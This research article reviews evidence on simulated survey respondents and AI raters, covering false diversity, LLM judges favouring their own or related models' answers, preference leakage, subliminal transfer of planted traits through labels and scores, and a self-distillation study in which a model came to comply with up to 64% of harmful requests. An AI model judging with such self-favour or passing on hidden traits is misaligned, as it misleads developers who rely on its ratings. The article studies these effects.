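Developers can make a model's answers more random to try to recover the lost variety. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a high temperature and a sampling method called min-p, which discards words with too low a probability. They compared pairs of replies to the same request and scored their similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

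That threshold may exaggerate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of reply pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same request. Jiang and colleagues also had no human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues still found repetition, though. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied, so developers may get more variety by asking for different ideas than by raising the temperature. Their critique covers writing, not the results on ratings.

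Randomness in simulated raters also hides consistent minorities. Suppose the same 30% of a group object to every reply that mocks religion. If each member of a simulated panel has an independent 30% chance of objecting to each of these replies, the panel's label distribution is right for every reply. But only 9% of its members would object to both of two replies, compared with 30% of the real group. With ten replies, practically no simulated member would object to all of them, while the same 30% of the real group would.

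### What a sample of 5,000 twins is worth

Pew's April survey illustrates the false precision that Huang and colleagues describe. For a random sample of 4,981 people, the number of twins in that survey, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,981) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. Simulated approval of President Trump was 46%, so the true figure would seem to lie between about 44.6% and 47.4%. The human survey put it at 34%.

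One model answers for all the twins, so they share an error that the margin of error doesn't include. The 4,981 twins were about as accurate on this question as a random sample of 16 real people, which would typically miss by about 12 points.

Readers can't make this adjustment if they don't know that a result is simulated. In March 2026 the news site Axios ran a story with findings from Aaru, a company that simulates populations with AI, and didn't label them as simulated. Readers would naturally have taken them for real people's answers. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research has since developed a disclosure tool (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). Rating datasets need the same kind of disclosure, because a developer can't tell a simulated minority from a real one by looking at the numbers.

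### The best evidence for realistic disagreement

Models' answers partly reflect which texts divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with human coders, holding out one of three coders at a time. In the studies with more reliable coders, the models' average agreement with the held-out coder was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided people, and small changes to the prompt affected their answers more on those texts.

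A developer could use this to decide which replies to send to a human panel. It is weaker support for replacing the panel, because a text can be difficult for both models and people without their labels splitting in the same proportions. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes recent findings that model label distributions partly match human ones, with differences between models.

Developers may get a more realistic picture of disagreement by asking a model what share of raters would say yes than by simulating the raters one by one. Ni and colleagues tested both methods, asking the same model either for the share directly or for ten repeated answers. The direct question gave a closer estimate of the real share in 92.5% of the comparisons on ordinary items and 98.3% on contested ones. Repeated answers were better only for finding the majority label. On contested hate speech, the best language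 model's estimates were off by 17 points, compared with about 25 for the small models trained on human labels.

Simulated voters can also be accurate on subjects that pollsters have covered heavily. *AI-generated survey data* lists a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3's simulated vote choices correlated with real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, though it failed for independents. Verasight, which sells human surveys and so has an interest in the outcome, tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Its report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found errors of about 2 points on much-polled political questions and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. In its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated data missed the margin in 14 races by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages. That is a respectable result for a simulation,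 but there are decades of published election polls and no comparable record of ratings for a new chatbot behaviour.

### Checks for false diversity

Without any human data, a developer can count how many answers each simulated panel leaves unused. If only one person in a thousand would choose an answer, a random panel of 5,000 people would leave it unused less than 1% of the time, so frequent unused answers suggest that the model gives some answers too rarely. Running the same profiles on a model from another company takes only slightly more work. If the panel's answers change from mild to extreme, as Pew's did, at least one of the two results is wrong.

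Other checks require enough human ratings per item to show a distribution. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that capturing the range of opinion generally takes more than ten raters per item, while about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. A developer might therefore ask 20 people to rate each of 50 replies, split the raters at random into two halves, and measure how much the halves' label distributions differ. A simulated panel the size of one half should differ from the human ratings by about the same amount. If it differs by much more, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

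The developer can use the same ratings to check whether the simulated people are consistent. For each pair of replies, the developer compares the share of real raters who object to both with the share of simulated raters who do. This would reveal a panel whose disagreement is only random. If the raters include enough people from two groups, the developer can also check whether the groups differ as much among real raters as among simulated ones. This would catch exaggerated differences like those in Pew's results.

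The test by Calderon and colleagues for replacing human raters isn't enough here, because a model that always gives the majority's answer can pass it. Nor is it enough to pass the other checks on old questions. *synthetic respondents* lists a study by Kim and Lee in which a model trained on survey data ranked a person who agreed with a statement above one who didn't 87% of the time for questions in its training data, but 73% for questions it had never seen. The replies in the test should therefore be new to the model, and some should show the behaviour the developer plans to ask the simulated panel about.

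## Do a model's biases return to it through simulated ratings?

A simulated rater's errors do more damage if they pass into later models, which may then serve as raters themselves. Circularity occurs when a model's biases shape the data developers use to train or test it or its successors. Experiments have found several parts of this loop. Many model judges favour answers from their own model, or from models trained on its output, and AI reviewers trained on AI-written reviews use a narrower range of ratings. There is much less evidence for a complete loop through simulated groups.

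### How a bias can come back

Suppose 30% of users object when a chatbot jokes about religion, but a developer's simulator predicts 22%. This error can return to the model in three ways.

The first is that the chatbot and the simulator may come from the same base model or have learned from much the same text. In that case, the chatbot may joke too freely for the same reason that the simulator underestimates the objections, and the ratings then do little to correct the chatbot. Human raters make mistakes too, but theirs are less likely to match the chatbot's.

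A bias can also return when the same simulator provides both the training labels and the test ratings. The developer trains the chatbot until the simulated panel accepts its jokes, then uses the same panel to test the finished chatbot. The panel understates the objections again, and the results don't show that it has. PERSONA came close to this arrangement, since GPT-4 wrote both answers in each pair and then chose between them. The "true" labels in the training experiments on Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition also came from a language model.

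The third route is published text. Users post the chatbot's replies, or the developer releases the simulated ratings as a dataset. Another company's model trains on this material and learns that only 22% of people object. If that model is later used to simulate raters, its figure may be even lower.

### A loop that shrinks a minority

An invented example shows how the third route could compound. Suppose each new simulator learns the shares of opinion in its training data and then sharpens them, as instruction-tuned models often do when they put too much probability on the commonest answer. It raises each share to the power 1.5 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

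new share = p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

For a view held by 30% of raters, 0.3^1.5 is 0.164 and 0.7^1.5 is 0.586, so the new share is 0.164/0.750, or 22%. The next simulator learns from those labels and sharpens them again. The last column of the table shows the result when the developer replaces 20% of the labels with human ones in every round.

| Round | Simulated labels only | 20% human labels |
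| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 22% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% |
| Eventually | 0% | 8% |

Human labels slow the decline in the view's share and stop it at 8%. When the share is 8%, the simulator reduces it to 2.5% in the simulated labels, and mixing four-fifths simulated labels at 2.5% with one-fifth human labels at 30% gives 8% again. To keep the share at 20%, the developer would need human labels for nearly half the data in each round.

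This example illustrates the logic but does not measure a real effect. The minority view's share keeps falling only because every simulator sharpens the shares again. If only the first simulator did so and the rest reproduced their labels faithfully, the share would stay at 22%. With an exponent below 1, it would grow toward half.

Some evidence supports the assumed direction. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models that predict how individual raters will judge a text do better for raters who tend to agree with others.

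### How strongly judges favour their own answers

Most evidence on the first route comes from ordinary model judges, which compare answers for quality without simulating a particular person. A judge that often prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell which.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with the combined verdict of three other models. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested, with half a billion parameters, gave its own answers a win rate 42 points above that verdict. The 14-billion-parameter version exceeded the verdict by only 2 points. Style accounted for part of the bias. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, a small Llama model's excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

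Some models prefer other models' answers to their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Of the 20 models they tested, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. Both studies measured quality with language models, so they would have missed any bias that all the models share.

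*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study with newer models, found self-preference in all eight models it tested. The study used 13,760 judgments from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model answered 620 questions from American physicians and then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was slightly smaller when the models were told who had written each answer. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were right.

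Part of the self-preference in earlier studies is an artefact. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and may pick its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of open-ended requests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave its own worse answers a 39% chance of being the better ones and other models' worse answers about 32%, so only 7 points of the effect were specific to its own work. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this substitution. Some models still showed a clear bias. On a test of general knowledge, the largest Qwen 2.5 model kept 19 of its 62 points of self-preference.

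Uncertainty probably can't explain the medical result in the same way. A judge that was merely unsure would rank answers closer to the middle, which would push a good answer down. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers came second overall, yet Terra ranked them 2.2 places higher than the other judges did. Uncertainty could explain some or all of the effect for the two Qwen models, whose answers came last.

The check used by Roytburg and colleagues also excludes mistakes that models share, which matter for circularity. If two models make the same mistake, a judge may accept the other model's version as readily as its own. The check rightly does not count this as self-preference, but when models have a common ancestor, a bias returns through these shared mistakes.

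### Favour within model families

Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, and no model judged its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three. This gap remained after accounting for human verdicts. Adding a judge from one competitor's family to a panel can therefore change which model wins. Such panels reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

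Judges may favour their own family's answers partly because those answers are more familiar. On average, each word of these answers was about twice as predictable to a judge as the words of other families' answers. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated favour by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause.

These findings apply more directly to testing than to training. A test often compares different models, so a judge that favours one of them can change which model wins. During reinforcement learning, all the replies usually come from the model being trained. A judge that likes that model's writing in general raises every score by about the same amount, which gives no reply an advantage because only the differences between scores matter.

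Familiarity could still narrow the model's range, even if the judge had no preference for any author. If a judge prefers text it finds predictable, it will reward the most typical replies, and training will make the model write more of them. Awuni and colleagues didn't train any models, so this remains a conjecture.

### One model as teacher and examiner

The second route has more direct evidence. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the copies against each other.

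The score measures how much better a trained copy of a model does when its own teacher is the judge. If the teacher gives the copy a win rate of 60% and the rival judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above that average. The score averages this excess over the two copies in a match. For a small Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher.

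| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The effect grew with the share of synthetic data and did not disappear below any threshold. It was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics, which is a concern for ratings of offensiveness or harm.

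In most of these experiments, the smaller model learned to copy the teacher's writing. A simulated rater only supplies labels, so the closest test is one where the teacher chose between two existing replies and the smaller model trained on those choices. The score in that test was 5.2%. Labels therefore seem to pass on much less of the teacher's preferences than text does, at least in a single round.

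The judges couldn't reliably recognise the answers of models they had taught. The teaching had left detectable traces, since a small classifier could tell the three copies' answers apart 82% of the time. A developer will probably not learn much by asking a judge whether it has any connection to a reply.

### Ratings that narrow from one model to the next

The best test of the third route uses scientific peer review. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on official reviews from a machine-learning conference and had it review the next year's papers. They then trained successor models on different mixtures of official and AI-written reviews and tested them on 2,000 other papers.

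| AI-written reviews in training | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.1% | 33.4% |
| A third | 8.9% | 43.3% |
| All | 11.2% | 40.0% |

When AI wrote only a third of the training reviews, the share of ratings at 3 fell by more than half. Adding more AI-written reviews didn't narrow the ratings further, but it made the text of the reviews more alike. When AI wrote all the training reviews, separate reviews of the same paper were about 11% more similar than when it wrote none.

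As in the invented loop, a less common rating became rarer. But a rating of 3 means that a paper is weak, and it isn't the view of any particular group. Ho and colleagues report that weaker papers increasingly received a 5 or a 6, so part of the change was that the model became more lenient. They also used only one fairly small model and at most two rounds of AI-written reviews.

### Traits hidden in scores

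A bias might also spread through ratings unrelated to it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model instructed to love cats could pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers alone. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually weakened or vanished if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. In one setting, a model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the training instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

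In those experiments, the second model copied what the first had written. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone can pass on a bias. One copy of a Qwen model wrote lists of numbers, and another copy, the judge, was instructed to love a certain animal and only chose between the lists. Training the first copy on these choices increased its preference for the animal, and training it on reversed labels decreased that preference. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases. However, the researchers had amplified the signal by selecting the lists whose probability rose or fell most when the judge received the instruction.

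In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed this amplification and used the judge's whole score as the reward. The trained model picked up the trait in 17 of 46 combinations of model, animal and type of text. The shifts were small. A mid-sized shift changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several cases the animals the trained model chose hardly changed. The models were also very small, at 1 to 2 billion parameters. But when they repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies also appeared in the trained models' answers.

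In Kim and Choi's experiments, judges with different favourite animals shared 96% to 99.6% of their effect on training, because they were the same model underneath. In the experiments with numbers, changing "love" to "hate" left most of a judge's leanings in place, so they came mainly from the animal's name, not the attitude toward it. Kim and Choi didn't test group labels, but if those work similarly, a panel of personas played by one model would push training in nearly the same direction whatever their identities. Some of the remaining difference between personas would come from the prompt's wording, not the groups' opinions.

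### Simulated users in repeated training

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) did put simulated people into a repeated training loop. The study had a model predict what it would say after receiving a user's comment, then trained it to say the same without the comment, and repeated this many times. A smaller model played the user, who was either enthusiastic or practical and was told to accept refusals. The training used 20 harmful requests that the model had at first refused or answered safely.

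A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters became less likely to refuse requests, even though the simulated users praised its refusals. On a separate safety test, it complied with up to 64% of harmful requests, compared with 31% before. The 64% figure comes from the stage of training with the worst scores. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't have this effect.

The users expressed no wish for harmful answers, so this isn't a case of a rater's bias returning to the model. Replacing their comments with the single word "Excellent" did even more damage. The experiment suggests that a developer can't predict the effect of repeated training on simulated feedback just by reading the feedback.

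A loop can also form without training. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) describes simulated people with different personas who rated films in turn and could see earlier ratings. In one typical case, opinions were mixed at first, then one side gained a slight lead and the minority soon fell silent. A developer can avoid this by hiding the earlier ratings.

None of these studies used personas to estimate what real demographic groups think. Chen et al., Yang et al., Ansari et al., Roytburg et al., Awuni et al. and Li et al. tested ordinary model judges, and Ho et al. tested AI reviewers. The judges in the work on hidden traits had an assigned preference but no demographic identity.

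### Whether written principles fix the values

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that written principles, like those in Constitutional AI, decide the labels, and not the model's taste.

In the medical study, judges normally scored each answer for accuracy, usefulness and three other qualities before ranking the answers. When Ansari and colleagues removed these criteria for 100 of the questions, self-preference was 1.26 places, about the same as the 1.22 places with them, so the criteria apparently did not reduce it.

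Criteria work better when they determine the verdict. Yang and colleagues made the judge choose between two answers on each of five criteria, then picked the answer that won on most of them. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in models where it was strong, leaving about two-thirds of it.

Principles are also limited as a way to reproduce disagreement. An instruction to prefer the less offensive reply relies on the model's estimate of what offends people and how many people it offends. A developer could add a principle stating that 30% of users object to jokes about religion, but would have to ask people to get that figure.

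### Raters from other model families

Choosing a rater from another company seems to remove some of the problem. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of hidden traits when the judge came from a different model family. Judges' bias toward their own model family also matters less if no judge on the panel is related to the model being trained.

Using a different model as the rater doesn't remove the biases that most models share. Li and colleagues found almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%, but their score measures the difference between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both rated the same features highly in both trained copies, the score would be zero and the bias would still reach the copies.

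Shared errors also make a mixed panel less diverse than it looks. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), which found that a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes. An average correlation of 0.44 between the judges' errors is enough to produce this. Developers should still use judges from other model families to avoid favouritism, but shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence that the ratings match human opinion.

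### Fresh human data

Human ratings are the most promising way to break the loop, but mixing them with synthetic data may not be enough. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, ratings narrowed even when two-thirds of the training reviews were official ones, and a second round with AI-written reviews made the narrowing worse. Replacing the synthetic data largely worked. After a second round with only official reviews, models that had earlier trained on AI-written reviews produced reviews about as varied as those of models that hadn't.

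Developers can rarely afford to replace all the simulated ratings with human ones. They can get more from a small number of human labels by using them to correct the simulated ones. Suppose each round of the invented loop has 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them human. If the developer only mixes the human labels with the simulated ones, the minority view's share is 8%. But if the human labels come from 2,000 randomly chosen people, the developer can also use them to estimate the true share, which is 30%, to within about 2 points. The developer could then correct the simulated share in every round, and the minority view wouldn't shrink, although this correction is still less useful for training a reward model.

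Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in adjusting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples rather than adding instructions to its prompt. The judge, GPT-4, wrongly preferred the answers of models trained on its output more often than it wrongly rejected them. The gap between the two rates was about 18 points with the extra instructions, while adjusting the scores cut it to 7.

The ratings have to come from people, not from chatbots that the raters use. More data from the same dissenters may not be enough. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* finds no significant link between how many ratings a person contributed and how well models predicted that person, although this result is only correlational.

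### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have trained models over several rounds on simulated ratings from demographic groups and then asked members of those groups about the results. Such an experiment could use Kim and Choi's paired design. Researchers would build two simulators from the same model and plant a bias in the first, for example by making it understate one group's objections to religious jokes by eight points. They would train a chatbot with each simulator, use each chatbot as the next simulator, and repeat this for at least three rounds. Since the two runs would otherwise be the same, a consistent difference between them would come from the planted bias. Growth in that difference from round to round would mean the loop was amplifying the bias, while a decline would mean training was gradually removing it.

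Further pairs of runs could each test one remedy: written principles, a simulator from another family, human labels mixed into the data, or human labels used to correct it. After every round, people from each group would rate new replies from both chatbots. Distinguishing a 30% objection rate from a 22% rate takes about 470 independent ratings per group for each chatbot. At the $1.30 Banerjee and colleagues paid per human comparison, each set of 470 ratings would cost about $600.
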